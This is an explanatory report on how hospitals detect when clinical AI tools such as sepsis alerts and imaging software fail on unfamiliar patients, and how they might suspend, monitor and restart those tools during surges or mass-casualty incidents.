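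A neural network condenses all this into a shorter list of numbers, and the software compares the list with two reference sets from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. It first calculates $\eta$, a measure of how little a case resembles the rest of the set, and then a p-value for the new patient:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of the } M \text{ reference cases with } \eta_i \ge \eta_{\text{new}}}{M}$$

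COMPOSER compares the patient with two sets of reference cases. For each set, $p$ is the share of cases at least as unusual as the patient. If 30 of a set's 1,000 cases are at least that unusual, $p$ is 0.03. When $p$ is 0.05 or lower for both sets, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no sepsis score for that hour.

Shashikumar and colleagues chose the reference sets by trying different limits on missing data and prediction error, and keeping those that gave the best results, with extra weight on not missing sepsis. A patient therefore counts as familiar if the record resembles ones that were reasonably complete and that the model handled well, which are not necessarily typical. That probably explains why the "indeterminate" label was so common. In intensive care, COMPOSER applied it to 25–28% of the hours without sepsis, whereas a random sample of ordinary patients would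 have failed the test about 5% of the time.

The "indeterminate" label was about half as common in the hours when a patient was developing sepsis, applying to 12–14% of those hours in intensive care and 7–10% in emergency departments. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had all of those hours labelled indeterminate. The model's area under the curve was 0.925–0.953 across six groups totalling 515,720 patients from San Diego and Emory University Hospital.

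Shashikumar and colleagues attribute a large fall in false alarms to the label. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. For a unit with 20 beds, that is about 21 a day instead of 142. But COMPOSER also handles old measurements differently from the ordinary network, so the label may explain only part of the fall. The positive predictive value also hardly changed, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network. If false alarms fell by 85% and alerts were right about as often as before, correct alerts must have fallen almost as steeply. That is inconsistent with thresholds meant to catch 80% of septic hours, unless the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

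Two emergency departments in San Diego turned on COMPOSER's sepsis alerts in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next five months with the two years before, covering 6,217 adults with sepsis. After the change, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% in a statistical forecast based on the earlier period. That difference would mean 22 lives saved. The alerts were also manageable, at fewer than two per nurse per month.

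More than half of the reported improvement depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen, because actual mortality in the earlier period was 10.3%. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the study was not randomised. Because the study evaluated the alert as a whole, it can't show whether the indeterminate label helped or what happened to the patients who received it.

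The 2021 paper says it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate patient. It suggests separating patients with too little data, who may just need more blood tests, from those whose data are complete but unusual. Otherwise, a nurse who sees only alerts can't tell an indeterminate patient from one at low risk.

Neither study included anyone under 18, so neither shows whether COMPOSER's built-in detector would flag a child as unlike the patients it was trained on. The hospital didn't rely on the detector for this, because a separate rule restricted the alert to patients aged 18 or older.

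### Confident errors

Using the model's own confidence instead of a separate detector would be simpler, but it works only if confidence matches accuracy. When a model reports about 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time (Tang and Chen, 2026, *OmniMed-Jev*). Overconfidence leads clinicians to accept the model's errors without checking them, while an underconfident model sends them cases it could have handled, which wastes their time during a surge, when they have the least to spare.

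A model can be most confident about the patients it understands least. Many models convert a raw score $z$ into a probability with the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A hypothetical model scores heart enlargement at half a point for every percentage point of the cardiothoracic ratio above 50%. An adult at 51% gets a score of 0.5 and a 62% probability of an enlarged heart. A newborn at 58%, which is normal at that age, gets a score of 4 and a probability of 98%. If the hospital sends only uncertain cases to a radiologist, the radiologist reviews the adult's scan but not the newborn's false alarm. A distance-based detector might not flag the newborn either, because many adults with heart failure also have a ratio of 58%.

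Lu and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in a model that rates breast density on mammograms. On images from the kind of scanner it was trained on, the model was right 70% of the time. On images from another kind of scanner, its accuracy fell to 51%, but its average confidence was about 83%. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number before converting it into a probability. Dividing by 2 would lower the newborn's 98% to 88%. On the mammograms, scaling reduced the average gap from 32 percentage points to 17, which is still too wide for a hospital to trust the model's confidence.

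Another limitation of novelty detectors is that, as with the brightened photographs, the tool may be right about an unfamiliar case and wrong about a familiar one. Even a perfect detector would not have helped the sepsis patients whom the first Epic model missed at Michigan, because they were adults of the kind the model was built for. It would also have withheld a working tool from the children in the radiotherapy study. How much a detector helps depends on how often unfamiliar patients are also the ones the tool gets wrong, which varies from tool to tool.

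Unfamiliar patients and doubtful answers also call for different next steps. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system built around COMPOSER. It keeps the indeterminate label for unfamiliar data, but adds a language model for patients whose sepsis score falls in a middle range where alerts are rarely correct. The language model checks for 19 conditions, including several that resemble sepsis, such as a blood clot in the lung. This extra check makes sense for patients like those in the training data whose symptoms are ambiguous, but it's less promising when the record is wrong or nearly empty.

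### Locating errors in infants' hearts

Paul Fischer and Ece Özkan Elsen of the University of Basel tried to detect a model's errors more directly. In *VIDS-Seg*, they trained models on Stanford ultrasound images of adults to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They then ran the models on images of children without retraining and compared 5,796 outlines with experts' tracings.

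| Age | Outlines | Overlap with expert (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 304 | 0.84–0.85 |
| 1 to 2 | 442 | above 0.90 |
| 3 to 5 | 702 | above 0.90 |
| 6 to 12 | 1,982 | above 0.90 |
| 13 to 18 | 2,366 | above 0.90 |

The heart software's performance dropped clearly only in infants, with all three methods tested. At the Korean hospital, the chest X-ray software's problems extended to two-year-olds. A hospital that applied one tool's age limit to the other would either withhold heart software that works on toddlers or use X-ray software on them that doesn't.

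The three methods differ mainly in how they estimate uncertainty. One is an ensemble of ten networks. PHiSeg, designed to reflect the differences between experts' tracings, generates 20 plausible outlines of the same image. The new method, VIDS-Seg, addresses a gap in standard Bayesian models, which learn a range of plausible parameters from the training data. That range stays the same for every new image, so nothing makes the model less certain when the patient is an infant.

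VIDS-Seg makes the range depend on the new image. A small second network compares the image's features with a summary of the training images and sets a range for the parameters of the main network's last layer. The range should widen when the image is unfamiliar. Since no children were available for training, the researchers simulated unfamiliar patients by drawing 40 small random samples of adults, some of which differed by chance from the full group.

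The software then draws 20 versions of the last layer and averages their answers. If $\bar{s}$ is the average probability that a pixel belongs to the ventricle, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$\mathcal{H} = -\bar{s}\log\bar{s} - (1-\bar{s})\log(1-\bar{s})$$

which is zero when $\bar{s}$ is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5. Fischer and Özkan Elsen measured how well the resulting map of uncertainty matched the map of actual errors, with 1 as a perfect match. They repeated the comparison after temperature scaling fitted on adults.

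| Method | Children of 1 and over, unscaled | Children of 1 and over, scaled | Infants, unscaled | Infants, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Scaling helped every method, so part of the problem was that the models were too confident overall. VIDS-Seg still performed best, and its advantage over the ensemble was statistically significant in both age groups. Scaling with a single number can raise or lower uncertainty across an image, but it does little to concentrate that uncertainty where the model is wrong.

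These figures show that VIDS-Seg is better at indicating which part of an outline is doubtful, but not that it can identify which patients' outlines are doubtful. The measure compares the pattern of uncertainty with the pattern of errors inside one image, and it would hardly change if the overall level of uncertainty doubled. To know when to suspend the tool for an infant, the software would need total uncertainty to be higher for images with bad outlines than for images with good ones, and the study doesn't report that comparison. The study also classed the infants as out-of-distribution because the models did worse on them, so it can't show how well unfamiliarity predicts error.

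For a more practical test, the researchers used the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. They treated a value below 50% as poor heart function. In infants, the area under the curve for detecting poor function was 0.94 with VIDS-Seg, 0.90 with the ensemble and 0.81 with PHiSeg. Each ultrasound study supplied two outlines, so the 304 outlines came from about 152 studies, and the difference between 0.94 and 0.90 could be due to a few babies.

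Fischer and Özkan Elsen propose alerting the clinician when entropy passes a threshold, but they don't test a threshold, and they concede that the signal may not be good enough for an alert without further calibration. They describe the method as a safety layer for any deployed model that outlines organs, but it has had no prospective test on patients. It leaves the main network unchanged but needs access to that network's internal features and to training images, which a hospital that buys a closed commercial product is unlikely to have.

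### Learned deferral

The detectors described so far ignore the clinician who takes over. Learned deferral includes that person in the calculation. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier $h$, which makes the prediction, and a rejector $r$, which decides whether to hand the case to an expert. The aim is to minimise the errors of the whole system:

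$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\ne y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbb{1}\{m\ne y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $m$ is the expert's. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases it hands over. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model is 80% likely to be right about a case and clinicians get such cases right 90% of the time, it should defer. If it is 60% likely to be right and clinicians get such cases right half the time, it should answer. A novelty detector would treat the two cases identically if they seemed equally different from the training data.

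Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a penalty $c$ for asking the expert. The model then defers only if its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's chance minus $c$. With a penalty of 0.05, the model in the first example still defers, because 80% is below 85%. If a mass-casualty incident raises the penalty to 0.2, the model keeps the case, because 80% is above 70%. That is sensible as long as both estimates still hold, but the model learned them on ordinary days. An exhausted clinician may no longer be right 90% of the time, and the model's own accuracy may have dropped further.

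Learned deferral also needs past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's answer. A model trained only on adults has no such cases for infants, so it isn't trained to hand infants over to an expert.

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned-deferral methods with five measures of uncertainty. The task was to recognise glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. They made each method defer more and more images and measured accuracy on the rest, which should rise if the method defers the right ones.

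With ordinary images, accuracy rose as three of the uncertainty methods deferred more images, including the simplest, which just measures how close the model's probability is to 50%. Accuracy also rose at first with both learned-deferral methods, but it fell once one deferred more than about 15% of images and the other more than about 40%. Both were also hard to adjust, because a small change in the penalty for deferring could greatly change how many images they deferred. One had learned to defer mostly images of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them correctly.

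The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only two uncertainty methods still worked as intended. The ensemble was not one of them, although it had been the best of the seven at ranking eyes with glaucoma above healthy ones. The more successful was SWAG, which estimates a range of plausible parameters from the values they took during training. The other, a Bayesian neural network, produced uncertainty values so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. On noisy images, one of the learned-deferral methods handed over the cases it would have classified correctly and kept the ones it got wrong.

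The comparison favours uncertainty measures, but it covers only one image collection and one disease. Only about 3% of the images show glaucoma, so the test set, a tenth of the collection, would have had around 300 glaucoma images, and fewer after each round of deferral. One of the five uncertainty measures, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answer changes, did worse the more it deferred. A manufacturer's claim that its product "measures uncertainty" is therefore of little use until somebody has tested that method on that task.

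Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera that wasn't represented in the training collection, which is closer to what a hospital would face than artificial noise. None of the seven models classified those images acceptably, so there was no point in comparing how well they chose which cases to hand over. Handing over some cases helps only if the model gets a reasonable share of the rest right. A hospital using that camera would have to switch the tool off altogether.

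## What should trigger a hospital-wide suspension, and what should end it?

The scope rules and novelty detectors described so far check one patient at a time. A surge or mass-casualty incident changes conditions for everyone, so a hospital-wide suspension needs a broader trigger. The main candidates are an incident declaration, automatic monitoring of the tool's inputs or alerts, and staff reports. A declaration is probably the only one fast enough for a sudden incident, while monitoring is better suited to a surge that builds over weeks.

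| Trigger | Earliest it could act | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared incident | Before the first casualty arrives | An incident that brings few patients or doesn't affect the tool | A slow surge that nobody declares |
| Automatic monitor | After tens or hundreds of patients | A harmless change in the mix of patients | Alerts that become less accurate but no more frequent |
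| Staff reports | Hours to weeks later | Alerts that are tiresome but correct | Alerts that should have appeared and didn't |

### Stopping a tool when the hospital declares an incident

Hospitals already declare major incidents to call in staff and free up beds, and the same declaration could suspend certain AI tools. It requires no data on how the tools are performing, and it often comes before casualties arrive. Nearly all the delay in a hospital would come from deciding to suspend the tools, since switching them off takes almost no time. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that supervises AI agents doing administrative work, such as arranging a place in a nursing facility. Its kill switch acted in 0.13 milliseconds in a bench test.

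A limited search of hospital AI policies, downtime plans and major-incident plans found no published protocol that ties the suspension of an AI tool to a declared incident. Some hospitals may have such a rule in unpublished documents, but for now the idea is only a proposal. The California Hospital Association's *Incident Response Guides* (2024) cover mass-casualty incidents and IT failures separately, and none of the 16 guides has AI in its title. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) includes a module on predictive alerts, with a review of alert volume at least every six months. Its only fallback procedure is for when software that drafts clinical notes loses its connection.

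Downtime plans come closer to covering suspension. UVA Health's *Downtime Forms, Plans, Procedures, & Guidelines* lists a separate form for Glucommander, software that guides insulin infusions. It also lists an IT outage plan, which is an annex to the health system's emergency plan. A hospital with documents like these already has a fallback for at least one named tool, but it would need to add that a declared incident, as well as an outage, can trigger it. National Academies Press publishes a toolkit that helps hospitals choose indicators and triggers for decisions in a disaster, and AI tools could be added to that planning.

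Declaring a major incident will sometimes suspend a tool that is working well. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) uses "major incident" for any event that strains the emergency services, so a hospital could declare one for a flood that injures few people. But a short mistaken suspension does little harm. At Michigan, the first Epic model identified at most 17 patients a month with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so switching it off for 12 hours would have affected about 0.3 such patients on average.

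A suspension tied to a declared pandemic could last for months and might be unnecessary. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no loss of performance and no surge in alerts during COVID-19 at the two German hospitals they studied. They counted whether each patient triggered an alert at any point in the stay, so they could have missed an increase in repeat alerts, but their results give no reason to have switched the models off.

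A declaration can also come too late, because some casualties make their own way to the nearest hospital before anyone declares an incident. In a slow surge there may be no obvious moment to declare one, so the trigger has to be something the hospital measures.

### How quickly a monitor notices more alerts

The usual method is a control chart, which hospitals borrowed from manufacturing. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe how hospitals could use it on clinical AI. The chart tracks a figure, such as the share of patients who set off an alert, and signals when it leaves its normal range. A common upper limit is three standard errors above the usual share $p_0$, where $n$ is the number of patients counted:

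$$\text{limit} = p_0 + 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

If 9% of patients normally alert, the limit for 50 patients is about 21%. When the true share rises to 21%, a count of 50 patients therefore has roughly an even chance of passing the limit. A larger count lowers the limit and makes chance variation smaller. To catch a rise to $p_1$ 90% of the time, the hospital needs

$$n = \left(\frac{3\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

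which is about 130 patients for a rise from 9% to 21%. Smaller rises take far more.

| Share alerting rises from 9% to | Patients for an even chance of detection | Patients for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 820 | 1,810 |
| 15% | 205 | 480 |
| 21% | 51 | 132 |
| 30% | 17 | 47 |

The 24 American hospitals saw a rise of about this size in early 2020. They had about 420 patients each beforehand, which gives a limit of 13%, and their average share passed that limit in the third week after the first case. A monitor might therefore have prompted hospitals to consider a suspension about a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

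False alarms add up if the hospital checks often. With 50 patients and a steady alert rate of 9%, the chance of a false signal is about 0.4% per check. A hospital that checked ten tools every hour would get about one false alarm a day. Alerts also vary with the season, and Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected figure and charting the difference between it and the actual figure.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at catching a modest but lasting rise. It keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

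$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t)$$

To detect a rise in the alert rate from 9% to 21%, $w_t$ is +0.85 for a patient who triggers an alert and –0.14 for one who doesn't. While 9% of patients trigger alerts, the running total tends to fall back towards zero. At 21%, the total rises by about 0.07 per patient on average, and the chart signals when the total passes a chosen limit. Wu and colleagues use this method for trends, but their prototype responds immediately to single events such as a failed delivery.

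A hospital-wide chart could miss a sudden incident. If 40 casualties arrived at a hospital with 420 inpatients, and half the casualties set off sepsis alerts, the share of patients with alerts across the hospital would rise only to 12.6%, just under the limit. A chart for the emergency department alone would show the change much sooner, but only after staff had registered the casualties and entered some readings. Until then the model may have nothing to score, and alerts could even fall.

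Missing data may be a faster signal. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when its required inputs are unavailable. If 5% of new emergency patients normally have no recorded blood pressure and that rises to 50%, a chart of ten patients would detect the change about 95% of the time.

A tool can stay accurate when its inputs change. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a model for predicting blood culture results over 3,035 emergency department visits. The share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its control limits, but the model's accuracy stayed within its own. An automatic suspension triggered by the change in admissions would have withdrawn a tool that was working as well as before.

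*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring can also miss changes that matter clinically. For example, if viral fevers replaced bacterial ones, a sepsis model could send as many alerts as usual, but with more of them wrong. When the monitor signals a change during a slow surge, someone should therefore review the cases before stopping the tool. An automatic stop is easier to justify when essential data are missing.

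### Why a fall in accuracy takes longer to see

Ideally, a hospital would suspend a tool when its accuracy fell. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) expresses the test as

$$m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_{\text{val}}) - \delta_m$$

where $m$ is a measure of the accuracy of model $f$, $D_t$ is recent patients, $D_{\text{val}}$ is the patients used to validate it, and $\delta_m$ is the fall that the hospital will tolerate. The difficulty is that the recent patients need confirmed diagnoses.

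If a sepsis tool's positive predictive value fell from 20% to 10%, a limit set at three standard errors would need 144 alerts for an even chance of detecting the drop and about 250 for a 90% chance. At 40 alerts a day, that would take roughly four to six days. Staff would then have to wait for blood cultures and review the records.

An increase in missed cases takes even longer to detect. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40%, the hospital needs between 54 and 110 patients with sepsis. If 2% of patients have sepsis, that requires 2,700 to 5,500 patients in total, and someone has to check all of them for sepsis, including those the tool didn't flag.

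Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, estimated a similar data requirement by simulation. In an event modelled on COVID-19, a sepsis model they did not retrain ended with an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.87 for one they kept retraining. They concluded that a couple of months' data, or several thousand patients, would probably be enough to monitor such models. Collecting that much data may work in a pandemic, but the emergency phase of a bombing ends within hours or days.

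Feng and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome as a warning, such as survival at five days instead of 30, but five days is still too long to wait in a sudden incident. They also point out that treatment can make a good alert look wrong. If a tool predicts a drop in blood pressure and staff prevent it by giving fluids, the record shows an alert with no drop, so a more useful tool may look worse.

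### What staff notice

Staff reports have already led hospitals to suspend tools, as the nurses' complaints did at Michigan. The University Hospital of Bern made a more limited suspension while testing BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, in intensive care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how clinicians reported frequent alarms just after patients were admitted. The team analysed the logged alerts to decide what to suspend, then withheld only those from the first hour after admission.

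Reports also work in hospitals that have no monitor, and many may not have one. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Staff are unlikely to notice an alert that never appeared. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, Lawday, a quality leader, says that clinicians may see a gradual decline rather than a clear failure, leading to missed deterioration or unnecessary tests. Staff may also complain about correct alerts, especially when they have no time to answer them.

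How quickly a hospital can suspend a tool depends partly on who receives reports of problems. The AI policy of RDaSH, an NHS trust in England, asks staff to report concerns about a system's performance or safety. For events that could harm a patient, KHI's template also calls for notice to the chief nursing officer within an hour. Hospitals could sensibly add a rule that complaints from several wards in one shift go straight to whoever can suspend the tool, along with the latest alert chart. In a mass-casualty incident, though, the staff best placed to report a problem will be too busy to do so.

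### Which tools should stop

A declared incident shouldn't switch off every tool. A hospital could decide in advance what happens to each one:

| Tool | Proposed action in a sudden mass-casualty incident | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Mute for casualties; on the wards, send alerts to one nurse if anyone is free | Injuries can resemble infection, but existing inpatients can still develop sepsis |
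| Drug-interaction check | Keep on, and mark patients with no medication list | Two drugs interact whatever brought the patient in |
| Bed-planning tool | Keep the live bed count but hide the forecast | The forecast relies on ordinary admissions and discharges |
| Imaging worklist software | Return to an order set by clinicians | The software doesn't know who can benefit most from scarce treatment |

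The drug-interaction check has the strongest case for staying on, although it can't warn about a drug that nobody has recorded. ECRI's *When healthcare systems go dark* warns that clinicians may lose access to medication histories and allergy information in a digital outage. A hospital that switched off its drug checks would deliberately create part of that problem while its staff were prescribing in a hurry for patients they had never met.

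The plan should also keep adult tools blocked for casualties of unconfirmed age. Baxter and colleagues report that 40 of the 160 people who needed hospital care after the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing were children.

To carry out the plan, the hospital has to know which AI tools it runs. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) tells hospitals to register tools built into the health record, such as Epic's sepsis model, because they count as AI even when bought as part of a larger contract. The register could also list what to do with each tool in an incident and what replaces it.

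### Separate limits, a deadline and an override

If a monitor uses the same limit for stopping and restarting, the tool may switch on and off from day to day. Suppose a hospital has 420 patients, the true share who trigger an alert has risen to 13%, and the limit is also 13%. By chance alone, the daily figure would be above the limit on about half of days. With a restart limit of 10%, the tool would restart by mistake on only about one day in 30, and requiring three low days in a row would make that rarer still. Once the true share fell back to 9%, the daily figure would be below 10% on about three days in four, so the wait to restart wouldn't be long.

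A suspension that follows a declaration needs a deadline, perhaps 12 hours, so that nobody forgets it. When the deadline passes, the software should prompt a named person to renew or end the suspension. An automatic restart would be risky because casualties might still be arriving.

That person also needs the power to override the plan in either direction, for instance to keep a tool on when the incident turns out to be small. KHI's template suggests that the chief medical officer approve changes to alert thresholds, and the companion guide has hospitals record names, contact details and backups. For sudden incidents, the override should belong to a role that is staffed at all hours. Whether the person in that role has the legal authority to stop a tool is a separate question.

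### Bringing a tool back

If the hospital muted the tool instead of blocking it, staff can begin the return to use by reviewing the predictions the tool made in shadow mode, when its alerts were hidden. This record would show how many alerts staff would have received and for which patients. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that ran in shadow mode in a pediatric intensive care unit, making predictions every 30 minutes.

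Before restarting the tool, the hospital should first check that the data and the mix of patients have returned to normal. It can compare patients' ages, their reasons for admission and the share of missing readings with figures from the weeks before the incident. After a bombing, these may return to normal within days even though some casualties stay for weeks. The hospital could then restart the tool for everyone else and exclude the casualties until they go home.

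After a long surge, the earlier patient mix may never return. If it doesn't, the hospital will need a new baseline for its monitor, but it should check the tool's accuracy before setting one. Otherwise, alerts on 21% of patients could become the baseline when nobody knows whether those alerts are right.

A suspension has one advantage for measuring accuracy if the tool keeps running in shadow mode. Clinicians don't see its predictions, so they can't act on a correct alert and make it look wrong by preventing the event it predicted. Feng and colleagues say the best statistical approach is to withhold predictions from a random group of patients, which raises ethical questions.

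Clinicians might review 100 alerts that the tool would have sent. If 20 were right, the true share of correct alerts is probably between 12% and 28%. They would also need to review patients the tool would not have flagged. If none of 300 had sepsis, the rate among such patients is probably below 1%. This much review is reasonable after a suspension of several weeks, but after 12 hours a check of the inputs may be enough.

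Rerunning the tool on old test cases is not enough. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns software that grades other clinical AI, points out that fixed cases can't show whether the grading software is still reliable on current patients. It recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases.

The restart should happen in stages. In the design by Wu and colleagues, a hospital adjusts a troublesome threshold in shadow mode and returns it to use only after clinicians have reviewed it. A sepsis tool could come back on one ward first, with the stopping limit still in force. If it returned across the whole hospital, it might immediately send an alert for every patient already over the threshold. If that were 9% of 420 patients, staff would get about 38 alerts, compared with about three on a ward of 30.

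## How can a suspension fail without anyone noticing?

Even if a hospital has a sensible plan for suspending a tool, the tool can still be running when it should be off, or off when everyone thinks it is on. The model may be working as its developers intended. The fault lies in the suspension rule, the display or the restart, and it can be very hard for ward staff to spot.

| Failure | What the clinician sees | What the log shows | What would expose it |
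|---|---|---|---|
| An adult tool runs on a child | An ordinary result | A normal run | Test patients and a count of blocked cases |
| Staff read a blank as "nothing found" | No alert or finding | A block, or no entry at all | Different messages for "negative", "not run" and "suspended" |
| Staff dismiss a warning they see too often | A familiar box to click away | A warning that somebody acknowledged | The share of warnings dismissed, and why |
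| The tool never comes back, or returns with old settings | Silence, or slightly too few alerts | A suspension with no end, or a normal restart | A restart check |

Most of the evidence comes from older alerts that follow fixed rules. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues) describes 68 faults from 14 American health care sites. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Missing alerts were probably more common than these counts suggest, because 37 of the 68 faults were reported by users, and people rarely report that an alert failed to appear.

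### An adult tool runs on a child

Users notice absurd output. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that set off about 860,000 unwanted reminders. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. Many users reported the problem immediately.

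If an adult AI tool runs on a baby, its output can look ordinary. Babies do get sepsis and pneumonia, so a sepsis alert or a suspicious patch on a lung gives staff no reason to ring the help desk. The log will also show a normal run if the age rule is missing or a placeholder date of birth makes the system treat the child as an adult.

One of the 68 faults was in the age rule for an alert suggesting pneumococcal vaccination. The alert was meant for patients over 18, but a configuration error made it appear only for children. The rule had never worked, which was true in 37 of the 68 cases. A monitor that looks for changes would miss such a fault because it would have no working period to compare with.

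A correct age check can also apply to the wrong patient. According to an FDA recall notice, GE HealthCare's AW Server, which displays scans, may open the previous patient's exam when a user selects a new patient, with no error message. If software that ran an AI tool had the same fault, it could check an adult's age and then analyse a child's scan.

A hospital also cannot rely on a tool to reject unsuitable images. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave a commercial X-ray tool 300 images from mock exams, including 42 that it should have declined. It declined 41 but reported a pneumothorax on the other, a child's abdominal X-ray.

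Two checks would catch most of these failures. The first is a daily list of every result the tool produced for a patient whose record now shows an age below the minimum. The list should be empty, and it would pick up children whose placeholder birth dates staff have since corrected. The second is a count of the cases the rule has blocked. If a hospital X-rays 30 children a day and the rule has blocked none since Tuesday's update, the rule is broken.

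A child with an uncorrected placeholder date would escape both checks, so the hospital also needs to test the live system with made-up patients who have placeholder dates. Wright and colleagues found that some organisations forbid testing in the live system. They also found that several rebuild each rule by hand when they move it from the test system to the live one, so a rule that passed every test can still be wrong on the ward.

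### Would a clinician catch the mistake?

If the rule fails, the remaining safeguard is a clinician who doubts the output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, weakens this safeguard.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Accuracy was lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, falling from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

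Intensive care doctors did much better in a simulation described in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023). Each of 38 doctors worked through six sepsis scenarios on a mannequin, two of them with unsafe AI advice on doses. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, letting through about 13 of 76, and also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking showed that unsafe advice made them look more at the AI screen, but not significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have rejected the advice because it looked wrong, without going back to the patient's data to find out why.

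That probably explains the difference between the two experiments. The unsafe advice was a sudden under- or overdose, which an intensive care doctor would recognise, while a wrong mammogram category is much harder to notice. An adult tool's false report of an enlarged heart in a baby is more like the mammogram error, at least for a clinician who seldom reads children's X-rays.

A newer study supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated adult patients, with or without an AI assistant listening in. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8%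 of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it.

That last figure overstates automation bias, because doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The cases were hard, and some misled both the doctors and the software. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Hospital routines can add to the pressure to comply with an AI alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when an AI sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant the fluid could end up in her lungs, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered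 a drug to raise her blood pressure instead, but in a mass-casualty incident there might be no doctor close enough to intervene.

None of these experiments tested what clinicians do when the output is missing.

### A blank that looks like good news

People may not complain when a tool's output goes missing. One of the 68 faults affected an outside service that a hospital used to check whether the scans its doctors ordered were appropriate. A broken connection stopped the service's replies from reaching the hospital for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring detected the failure because the number of alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero.

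A Philips service that monitors patients' hearts at home had a much longer lapse. According to an FDA recall notice, some heart events recorded between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached the people who should have reviewed them, because an analysis step was disabled. The FDA gives the cause as "use error", which suggests that somebody had turned the step off or failed to turn it on. The missed events included dangerous heart rhythms, and the agency received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts*. The disabled step may not count as AI, but a doctor who received no report of an abnormal rhythm could easily have assumed that the patient's heart was healthy.

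Recall statistics don't show how common silent failures are. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reports 182 recalls among 950 AI devices, 44 of them for delayed or lost function. That category would include both obvious and silent breakdowns.

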